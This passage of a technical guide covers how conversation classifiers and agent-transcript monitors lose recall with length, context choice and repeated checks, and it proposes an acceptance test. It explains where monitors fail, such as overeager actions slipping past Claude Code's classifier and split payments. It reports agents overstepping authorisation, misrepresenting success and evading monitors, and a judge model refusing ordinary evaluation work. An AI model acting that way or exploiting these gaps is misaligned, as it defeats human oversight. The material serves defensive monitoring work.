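Recall improved in only one of the nine combinations, and the paper's headline result comes from that one. With Qwen3Guard, replacing the bullets with numbers lowered recall from 94 to 34 percent. The user's words were identical, so the drop must come from the format and not from lost information. On full conversations, Qwen3Guard's recall was exactly 54.9 percent in all three runs, which would be unusual for models trained separately.

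The main test includes no false positive rates, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100. In a smaller test that included 93 harmless conversations, Llama Guard caught 98 percent of 102 attacks and flagged only 1 or 2 percent of the harmless conversations, whichever format it used. The same approach caught at most a quarter of the attacks in SafeDialBench, so a good result on one collection of attacks may not carry over to another.

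Compressing a conversation by removing the chatbot's replies can delete the evidence of harm. In the example of the user who had eaten nothing for three days, the harmful message was one of those replies. Compression can also remove the question that gives a user's "Yes, do it" its meaning. *Defensive M2S* acknowledges that its method may miss signs that a chatbot has started to comply with a harmful request. The method is therefore better suited to judging what a user is trying to do than what a chatbot has done.

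A written summary that covers both speakers avoids this loss but can cause others. If it records that two players discussed meeting but omits the age one of them gave, the classifier may not flag the conversation. A team can measure such losses by having annotators mark the turns they needed for each decision, then counting how often the compressed version keeps the relevant details from those turns.

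### Keep a running state

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use a recurrent network to carry information from turn to turn. For each new message from the user, the system does the following:

1. A fine-tuned BERT encoder turns the message into a vector.
2. The recurrent network combines this vector with its stored state and updates the state.
3. A final classifier reads the new state together with the vector for the latest message, so that an openly harmful message can trigger a flag without any history.

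The update for each value in the state is

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *z*) *h*(*t* − 1) + *z* *c*(*t*),

where *h*(*t* − 1) is the old value, *c*(*t*) is a candidate computed from the new message and the old state, and *z* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much to replace. If *z* were always 0.2, the direct contribution of an old value would shrink to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, after ten turns and to about 1 percent after 20. The network computes a separate *z* for each value at every turn, so it can learn to preserve some information for longer. But the state has a fixed size, and a detail that seemed unimportant at turn 2 may be gone when it becomes relevant at turn 30.

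The test set had 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext caught 83 percent of the attacks, and 86 percent of its flags were correct, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.5 percent. Its F1 was 0.84, against 0.67 for the best of nine other systems. It took 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 64 for Qwen3Guard. Without a graphics processor, it took 474 milliseconds.

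Conversation length may have helped the recurrent network, which can easily learn to count turns. The attacks had a median of seven turns and a maximum of 49, while the harmless conversations had a median of four and a maximum of 18. Albrethsen and colleagues did not test a set with equal lengths. Scoring the test conversations by number of turns alone would show how much of the result length could explain. The attacks and the harmless conversations also came from different datasets, some of which had supplied other examples for training.

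The researchers also compared the full transcript with a window of the last five turns for four other models. The scores are F1.

| Model | Full transcript | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The window did at least as well as the full transcript for every model, even though the harm was supposed to be spread over the conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the losses with the full transcript to dilution, which is plausible, but F1 alone doesn't show whether the models missed more attacks or raised more false alarms. Since half the attacks had seven turns or fewer, a five-turn window often covered most of the attack. We therefore can't infer much from this result about attacks that develop over 30 turns, and a fixed window would miss an attack whose important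 messages were further apart than the window's length.

A team can test whether a running state loses early information by taking conversations in which one early turn is decisive and inserting 5, 10 or 20 harmless turns between that turn and the target. As a control, the team can insert the same harmless turns before the decisive one. Both versions are the same length, so if the score falls only in the first, the system has probably lost the early information.

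### Update a risk score from a few signals

The framework from Mishra and colleagues calculates three signals after every turn.

- **Drift** is the distance between the conversation's current content and its opening. An encoder turns each into a vector, and drift is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
- **Accumulated information** tracks what the chatbot has revealed about each person, organisation or place, and gives sensitive details more weight. The software squares the share of possible details revealed, so half a profile counts much less than half as much as a complete one.
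- **Refusal trend** measures whether the chatbot has been refusing less often, by default over a window of six turns.

The simplest version rescales the signals to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × information + 0.20 × refusal trend.

The first two signals can rise in any long conversation, because people change the subject and the amount of revealed information can't shrink if the chatbot only adds facts. CoSafe hides this problem because turn count alone perfectly separates its positive and negative examples, with an AUC of 1.0 compared with 0.9999 for the weighted sum. Many of its single-turn examples are harmful direct attacks, which the researchers counted as negative because nothing escalates gradually.

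The threshold that Mishra and colleagues set on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary ShareGPT chats they tested. When they compared CoSafe's attacks with ordinary chats that also had three user turns, the AUC fell to 0.083. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the ordinary chats nearly always scored higher than the attacks. The ordinary chats tended to change topic more, and the drift signal measures topic change, not harm.

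The information signal failed in a similar way on artificial conversations about collecting facts on a person. The harmful conversations were about invented people, while the harmless ones were about famous figures such as Marie Curie. The software detected more names and places in the harmless conversations, so those conversations scored higher, and the AUC was 0.159.

CRA-Net, the researchers' better version, feeds the three signals and five other features into a small recurrent network. To reduce its reliance on conversation length, they add a second output that predicts the number of turns from the network's state, and training adjusts the state to make that prediction harder. They also built artificial test conversations, all with eight user turns, in which the harmless conversations covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

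The table compares AUC on artificial conversations with AUC on the three-turn set of CoSafe attacks and ShareGPT chats. The researchers describe those attacks as human-written. The two guard models read the full transcript and were not trained on either set, while CRA-Net was trained only on artificial conversations.

| Classifier | Artificial conversations | Human-written conversations |
|---|---|---|
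| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.992 | 0.997 |

(The artificial set for CRA-Net had three kinds of attack, and the one for the guard models had five.)

All three were nearly perfect on artificial conversations, so those scores did not predict Llama Guard's failure on the other conversations. CRA-Net's AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 after a language model reworded the artificial conversations and the researchers retrained and retested it on the new versions. Its original score had apparently depended on a limited set of phrases.

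Qwen3Guard's result suggests that a good guard model with the full transcript can handle a three-turn attack without any special tracking. It says nothing about conversations long enough for dilution to matter. As noted earlier, a classifier could also do well on this set by recognising which dataset a conversation came from, and that applies to CRA-Net too. (The paper also lists a false positive rate of 100 percent for Qwen3Guard at 90 percent recall, which is impossible with an AUC of 0.997.)

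A classifier with an AUC of 0.919 can still detect attacks poorly in practice. At the threshold chosen on artificial conversations, CRA-Net caught only 21 percent of the human-written attacks, with a false positive rate of 2 percent. Catching 90 percent would have required flagging 16 percent of the harmless chats. In another test, with five kinds of artificial attack, the threshold that gave 90 percent recall flagged 80 percent of 1,000 ordinary chats. The researchers recommend setting the threshold on ordinary chats instead. When they did this, allowing at most 1 percent false positives, recall on the artificial attacks was 64 percent.

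CRA-Net did even worse on kinds of attack that weren't in its training data. When the researchers trained it on four kinds and tested it on the fifth, its AUC averaged 0.63 and was below 0.5 for two of the five kinds.

As built, the framework is barely faster than Llama Guard 3 on short conversations and slows down as they get longer, even though speed is supposed to be its main advantage. For an eight-turn conversation, the recurrent network took only 0.2 milliseconds, but calculating the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read a transcript of that length. At 128 turns, calculating the signals took 1,743 milliseconds per turn, because the software recalculated them from the growing conversation each time.

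A team can check whether any such score rises with length alone by running it on long harmless conversations and plotting the average score at each turn. Some of these conversations should change topic often, and some should contain many facts about public figures. A steady rise would mean a fixed threshold will eventually flag ordinary users just for talking longer.

### Tell the chatbot's decline from the classifier's

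Long conversations may also make the chatbot less safe, and a monitoring team could confuse a change in the chatbot with a change in its classifier. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a language model play a user who kept pursuing the same harmful request, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every chatbot reply. Across three chatbots and two requests, it labelled 85 to 100 percent of the first replies safe, but only 15 to 44 percent of the replies after about 100 messages.

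The obvious explanation is that the chatbots gave in, but every label came from a classifier that may have changed too. Let *p* be the true share of harmful replies, *R* the classifier's recall and *F* its false positive rate. The share of replies it flags is

*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*).

Suppose recall is 80 percent, the false positive rate is 5 percent and one reply in ten is harmful. The classifier then flags 12.5 percent of replies. If half the replies become harmful, it flags 42.5 percent. But it would also flag about 42.5 percent if one reply in ten were still harmful and the hostile conversation raised the false positive rate to 38 percent. Dilution could have the opposite effect, lowering recall and hiding part of a real decline in the chatbot's behavior.

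As the conversations continued, Llama Guard generally labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe but fewer of the chatbot's replies, which suggests that the replies really did get worse. A classifier that had started to flag everything would probably have flagged more of both. The evidence is weak because Llama Guard may treat the two roles differently, and Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the hostile context may have influenced the labels.

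Human labels can separate the two explanations, even when both are true. Annotators should judge a random sample of replies from early, middle and late turns, with the conversation in view. If the share they consider harmful rises in later turns, the chatbot has become less safe. If the classifier's recall or false positive rate against those labels changes between early and late turns, its performance has changed.

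An easier test uses replies whose labels don't depend on context. The team places the same replies at turn 2 and at turn 100 of real conversations and compares the classifier's verdicts. Any difference must come from the classifier, because the replies and their labels haven't changed.

### Choose between the last turn, a window, a summary and the full transcript

The best input is the shortest one that contains the evidence, provided the classifier can find the evidence in it. A team can measure both conditions if annotators mark the earliest turn they needed for each decision. For each possible input, the team can calculate the share *E* of harmful cases whose evidence is all present, and the classifier's recall *R* on those cases. If the classifier misses all the other cases, its overall recall is *E* × *R*. The figures below are invented.

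| Input | Evidence present (*E*) | Recall on those cases (*R*) | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Last 10 turns | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Summary plus last 10 turns | 90% | 85% | 77% |
| Full transcript | 100% | 65% | 65% |

Here the full transcript contains all the evidence but does worse than a ten-turn window. If a better classifier had a recall of 85 percent on full transcripts, that option would be the best of the four. The team should compare the options at the same false positive rate, and choose the shorter input when two are about equal. This leads to the following rule:

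- Use the last turn, meaning the target and the message it answers, if annotators rarely needed anything earlier.
- Use a window if they needed more but the important turns were close together. Set its length from the annotators' marks, and move it forward one turn at a time so that no boundary separates related messages.
- Use a summary or a running state if important turns are further back than the classifier can reliably handle. Keep the latest turns word for word, and make sure the summary records the facts that the policy depends on, such as ages, places, earlier refusals and anything the chatbot agreed to do.
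- Use the full transcript if it fits within the input limit and the classifier's recall holds up at that length. It is also the right input for a slower second review, where missing an early detail would be costly and only a few conversations need checking.

Running the classifier after every turn creates more chances for a false alarm, whichever input the team chooses. If each check of a harmless conversation had an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, a conversation with 20 checks would have an 18 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99^20). Successive inputs overlap, so the errors aren't independent and the real figure will usually be lower. The team should therefore measure the share of harmless conversations that receive at least one flag and report it separately for short and long conversations.

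## Set up and check a monitor for long AI agent transcripts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, for example by editing files, searching the web or making payments. Its transcript, which many papers call a trajectory, contains the user's instructions, the model's own text, and every tool call and its result. Unlike a chat, which is mostly messages, an agent transcript is mostly code, files and tool output, and the target is often an action, such as a command that deletes a folder.

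Whether an action is harmful can depend on an instruction from much earlier in the transcript. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it, but not if the user said an hour ago to leave it alone. The evidence can also be a detail in a tool's output. In an example from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay $150 to a supplier called Acme Vendor Solutions. The agent looks up the supplier and pays, even though the record names the account holder as "Global Payouts Inc". The payment command looks normal, even beside the user's request, so a monitor can catch the mistake only if it reads the record.

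### Which earlier findings apply to agents

Some of the problems described so far have appeared in tests on code or agent transcripts. Guard models missed more harm when the filler was code, and probes trained on short prompts missed attacks surrounded by code. A small guard model did very badly on agent transcripts until its developers trained it on that format. Renaming an agent's tools changed one monitor's verdicts, which is evidence that the monitor relied on a shortcut.

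Other findings come from different kinds of text, so applying them to agent transcripts is an inference. The experiments in which context changed human labels used tweets and comments. Annotators would probably also judge many agent actions differently after reading the user's instructions, but these experiments didn't measure how often. Joining context and target into one text lowered performance in tests of small encoders on comment threads. Tool output resembles the retrieved documents that changed guard models' verdicts, but those were encyclopedia passages, and log files may have a larger or smaller effect.

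### Guard models and judges on agent transcripts

ATBench has 1,000 transcripts, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns and about 4,000 tokens each. A language model generated them, usually with safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and human reviewers checked every label. Each classifier had to decide whether anything unsafe happened anywhere in the transcript. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

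| Classifier | Unsafe transcripts caught | Safe transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.4% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 31% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 71% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 74% | 23% |
| ShieldAgent (built for agents) | 81% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 87% | 40% |
| AgentDoG (built for agents) | 89% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 90% | 99% |

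GPT-5.4 had the best F1, but a monitor that flagged 40 percent of safe transcripts would be useless in most real settings. Newer models may do better.

The three chat guard models caught few unsafe transcripts, partly because their developers trained them for a different task. *AgentDoG* (2026) explains that such models classify the last message in a conversation, while an agent can do something unsafe at any step and still end with a harmless reply.

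Training mismatch probably explains more of the missed harm than dilution in long transcripts does. In the tests for *TRACE*, a version of Qwen3Guard caught only 24 percent of the unsafe transcripts in another collection, ASSEBench, even though transcripts in both of its parts average under 800 tokens by Li and colleagues' count. Fine-tuning the same model for the task raised its recall to 68 percent.

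Judging single steps doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *StepGuard* (2026) tested three guard models on three sets of whole transcripts and two sets of single steps. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 16 to 33 percent on whole transcripts and from 39 to 54 percent on single steps. But the single-step scores were 77 to 82 percent on the set whose name suggests openly harmful requests and 0 to 26 percent on the set whose name suggests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The kind of harm seems to matter more than the amount of text, although no two of these datasets contain the same cases.

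A model that judges whole transcripts instead may detect that something went wrong without locating the mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested this on agents that failed at their tasks, rather than on agents that caused harm. On software engineering transcripts, GPT-5.5 named the exact step of the mistake in 22 percent of cases and came within three steps in 49 percent. A verdict on a finished transcript also comes too late to prevent harm, as *PASTABench* (2026) points out, so an operator who wants to block an action needs a verdict on that action before it runs.

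Judges can also give too much weight to what the agent writes. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) compared language-model judges with human annotators on 100 transcripts. The judges often missed unsafe behaviour when the agent made the tool calls that fulfilled a request without agreeing to it in words. They also mistook login problems and tool errors for failure of the whole task.

### How results change with length

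Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, varied length and position together. They took transcripts in which an agent pays a user's debts and lengthened them with harmless email and file searches, in steps from under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens. At the beginning, middle or end, they inserted one of four violations:

- a payment to an address with one wrong letter
- a payment to the wrong person
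- a large forbidden payment split into small ones
- spending from a budget the user had ruled out

Each unsafe transcript had a safe twin. The judge gave every transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the main measure was

suspicion gap = (mean score of unsafe transcripts) − (mean score of safe transcripts).

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the whole transcript with a general prompt, the gap fell to about zero above 50,000 tokens. The researchers then had one model extract the relevant facts into a list and another judge only the list. With this method, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most of the violations.

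The comparison gives the list an advantage, because the extraction prompts named the facts to collect for each kind of violation and the general prompt did not. The general prompt also included the line "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious", although some violations were payments the user had not authorised. So the improvement may come from better instructions as well as the shorter text.

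Changing only the instructions can have a large effect on a monitor's accuracy. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine language models to detect when a service had shown one customer another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. Balanced accuracy was 59 percent with a general instruction and 84 percent with an instruction to check whether the value suited the field.

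Xu also varied the length of agent transcripts from 2 to 64 turns in a task where seven models compared two runs of the same request. Two models lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five held steady or gained up to 9. The average declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern. Results on short transcripts did not predict which models would do worse on long ones.

ATBench also has a subset in which an early event causes harm many steps later. GPT-5.4 caught 96 percent of these cases, compared with 85 percent of all unsafe transcripts in the same analysis. Llama Guard 4 caught 10 percent, compared with 34 percent overall. On a subset with long web-page code, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and AgentDoG scored 100 percent, but Llama Guard 4, ShieldAgent and Llama 3.1 8B scored zero. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything else, so its zero looks more like the result of truncation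 or unreadable output than of judging the transcripts safe. The percentages are consistent with subsets of only 25 to 50 transcripts.

### What developers show their monitors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the most detailed account from a developer. Claude Code is a coding agent that normally asks for permission before risky actions. In auto mode, a classifier makes those decisions. Some actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, skip the classifier. For the rest, a language model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding.

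The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or any tool output. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool output because it may contain injected instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

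| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removed about 95 percent of the false alarms but let through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the quick decision had caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

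Leaving out tool output can also remove evidence that the classifier needs. In the Acme example, this classifier would receive the request and the payment but not the record with the wrong account holder. A separate probe scans tool output for injected instructions, but the record contains none, so the probe would probably not help.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and the company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The commands could be recognized as dangerous without earlier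 context, so the test doesn't show whether auto mode can apply an old instruction equally well.

The same document also describes a case where more context helped. After outside testers found attacks that got through, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. A few relevant facts from a reliable source evidently affect the classifier differently than thousands of tokens of tool output do.

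OpenAI reviews its own staff's coding sessions after they take place. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the company monitored tens of millions of internal transcripts over five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees may also miss the subtle cases that the monitor misses.

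### Repeated checks and rare harm

False alarms from repeated checks add up faster in agent transcripts than in chats, because the transcripts are longer. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe transcript as a false positive if the monitor intervenes at any step. If the false positive rate per chunk is *f* and errors are independent, the rate for a transcript of *k* chunks is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If *f* is 1 percent and a harmless transcript has 64 chunks, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47 percent. To keep that chance at 1 percent, *f* must be 1 − 0.99^(1/64), or about 0.016 percent. Published rates are far higher. In *SafePred* (2026), four monitors wrongly flagged between 2.5 and 6.2 percent of safe steps on one set of web-agent transcripts. Even at 2.5 percent, a monitor would flag 40 percent of harmless 20-step transcripts if its errors were independent across steps.

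A monitor's errors within a transcript are usually correlated, because the chunks share a topic, a user and a style. If the monitor always made the same decision on every chunk of a harmless transcript, it would wrongly flag 1 percent of 64-chunk transcripts, the same rate as for single chunks. If its errors were independent, it would flag 47 percent. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose 5 percent of harmless transcripts involve security work. The monitor wrongly flags 15 percent of chunks in those transcripts and 0.25 percent of chunks in the rest, which still averages about 1 percent per chunk. It then flags nearly every security transcript and 15 percent of the others, or about 19 percent of all harmless transcripts. Correlation lowers the overall rate, but people who regularly do security work are flagged almost every time.

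Correlated errors also limit how much repeated checks can improve recall. If a monitor doesn't recognise a certain kind of harm, checking ten more chunks that contain it may not help.

The team can set the threshold by running the monitor on real harmless transcripts, recording the highest chunk score in each one, and choosing the threshold that only 1 percent of those highest scores exceed. Long transcripts have more chances to produce a high score, so they may need a separate threshold.

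When harm is rare, even a 1 percent false positive rate per transcript can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and the monitor has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. It catches 90 harmful sessions and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9 percent of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009 percent.

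Some harms can realistically be that rare. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of transcripts amount to at most about one alert per 10,000 transcripts. But the rate depends greatly on what counts as harm. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of agents evading monitors in a similar share. At a rate of 2 percent, about 65 percent of the example monitor's alerts would be correct.

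An operator can estimate the true share of harmful sessions, *p*, from the share flagged, *q*, the recall, *R*, and the false positive rate, *F*:

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

*Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends a correction of this kind, using a judge's measured miss rate to adjust reported quality. When harm is rare, a small error in *F* can change the result a lot. If the monitor flags 1.2 percent of sessions, *R* is 80 percent and *F* is 1 percent, then *p* is 0.25 percent. If *F* is instead 1.1 percent, *p* is half as large.

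### A local scan and a reader with the relevant history

A practical monitor can run a fast scan for explicit harm on every new piece of text and a slower check of selected actions that includes the history they depend on.

**The scan** reads each user message, command, file and tool result as it arrives, in overlapping windows if the text is long. It looks for things that are recognisable on their own, such as malicious code, a threat or a command that sends passwords to an outside address. It can be a probe, a guard model or something simpler. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. On one benchmark, no language-model judge had an AUC above 0.65, but a classifier based on weighted word counts reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. This shows that a small classifier trained on an operator's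 own kind of data can beat a general judge, although the test did not measure harm detection.

**The reader** is a language model that receives:

- the user's request and all later user messages, word for word
- the permissions that apply, and checked facts such as whether a repository is public
- the full action, including the contents of any script it runs
- the earlier steps that supplied the action's details
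- any flags from the scan

Software can find many of the relevant steps by searching backward for the names, file paths and account numbers in the action. In the Acme example, the account number in the payment also appears in the supplier record, so the software sends the reader that record, which lists the wrong account holder.

Every item needs a label for its source, because an instruction in a tool result doesn't carry the user's authority. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) is a useful model. It labels the context by source and trust, and includes warnings that this content is evidence and not a new instruction, and that an empty log from an earlier scan "is not proof of safety". The judge then decides separately whether the agent stayed within its permission and whether the behaviour was unsafe even if the user requested it. The template's 8,000-character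 limit on labelled context is worth changing, because it could cut off the decisive line of a long record.

The scan is unlikely to flag an ordinary payment, so the reader should also run before any action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, deletion, publication or change of permissions. It should periodically review a list of all such actions so far to catch large transfers split into small ones. It should also check a random sample of everything else to estimate how much the other triggers miss.

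| | What it misses | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Normal-looking actions that break an earlier instruction, and harm spread over several pieces | Security work, quoted attacks and test data |
| Reader | Cases that no trigger sends to it, evidence that the search fails to find, and consent that it misreads | Actions whose authorisation the search left out |

The backward search will fail if the wording changes, for example when a user says "never touch the old backups" and the agent later deletes a folder called "archive_2024". The reader should therefore receive every user message, which adds little text because users write so little of the transcript. If the user messages become too long, a written list of standing instructions can replace the oldest messages. A running memory is riskier. In *TRACE*'s tests, the safety score of a method that updates a memory at each step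 fell from 78 to 55 percent as the context grew. The score of a method that compressed the whole transcript at once and kept the original text fell only from 79 to 76 percent.

Some harm leaves no evidence in the transcript, so neither part of the monitor can detect it. For example, if a service shows a customer someone else's address and the address looks plausible, the transcript reads the same as one with a correct answer. Xu's models were right about half the time in such cases, no better than chance. They were right 90 percent of the time when they also received a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs. Operators need repeated runs or access records to find this kind of fault.

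### An acceptance test

The following test measures recall on the same cases as the length, position and relevance of the surrounding text change. It should run on the complete monitor and also score the scan and the reader separately.

1. **Collect about 200 pairs of short cases.** In half of them, the harm is explicit, and the harmless twin has a safe action instead. In the other half, both twins have the same action, but an earlier instruction forbids it in one and permits it in the other. A monitor that ignores the instruction must give both twins the same verdict. Datasets that identify the harmful step are the easiest to adapt. *DriftNet* (2026) lists several, including TraceSafe, which puts a risk into exactly one step, and StepShield, which marks where an agent starts to misbehave. ATBench labels only whole transcripts.

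2. **Check the labels and look for crude cues.** Decide how to label an attack that the agent resisted, since a monitor may reasonably flag the attack even though the agent did nothing wrong. Then test whether simple rules predict the labels. Two leading language models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's benchmark, but a simple count showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs.

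3. **Place every case in longer transcripts.** Use total lengths of, say, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. Put the action near the start, in the middle or near the end. Surround it with harmless steps from the same project in one version and from an unrelated project in another. This gives 24 conditions. For cases that depend on an instruction, also vary the distance between the instruction and the action while keeping the total length fixed. Check that no added step changes the correct label.

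4. **Fix the false positive rate.** Set the threshold on real harmless transcripts so that the monitor flags 1 percent of *transcripts*, and confirm the rate on a separate sample. Include long transcripts and sensitive but legitimate work. With 1,000 transcripts and 10 false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Showing that a rate is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm. People should read whatever the monitor flags, because a few of the "harmless" transcripts may not be.

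5. **Report recall for each condition, and count changed verdicts.** Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, warn that total accuracy can hide individual verdicts that flip when irrelevant context is added. For each case, record whether the monitor caught it in the short version and missed it in the long one, or the reverse.

6. **Count refusals, unreadable answers and truncated inputs separately.** In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any of the split-payment transcripts below 40,000 tokens, apparently because it took the question for a request to help with money laundering. A low recall figure alone would not have revealed the reason.

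The next table shows invented results at a 1 percent false positive rate per transcript.

| Kind of harm and monitor | 4,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit harm, scan only | 92% | 91% | 89% |
| Harm that depends on an instruction, scan only | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Harm that depends on an instruction, reader with full transcript | 82% | 64% | 37% |
| Harm that depends on an instruction, reader with selected steps | 79% | 76% | 73% |

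The scan works well on long transcripts but can't detect harm that depends on an instruction. Giving the reader the full transcript slightly improves recall on short transcripts but greatly reduces it on long ones. If the reader received the decisive instruction in 80 percent of the longest cases, a recall of 73 percent means it caught about nine in ten of the cases it had the evidence for. Better selection of earlier steps would then help more than a stronger model.

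The team should set the pass mark before seeing the results, for example at least 70 percent recall in every condition and a drop in recall of no more than 10 percentage points between the shortest and longest transcripts. A high average across conditions should not be enough to pass, because a monitor could achieve one while missing nearly everything in the longest sessions. The team should repeat the test whenever the monitor's model, its prompt or the agent's tools change.
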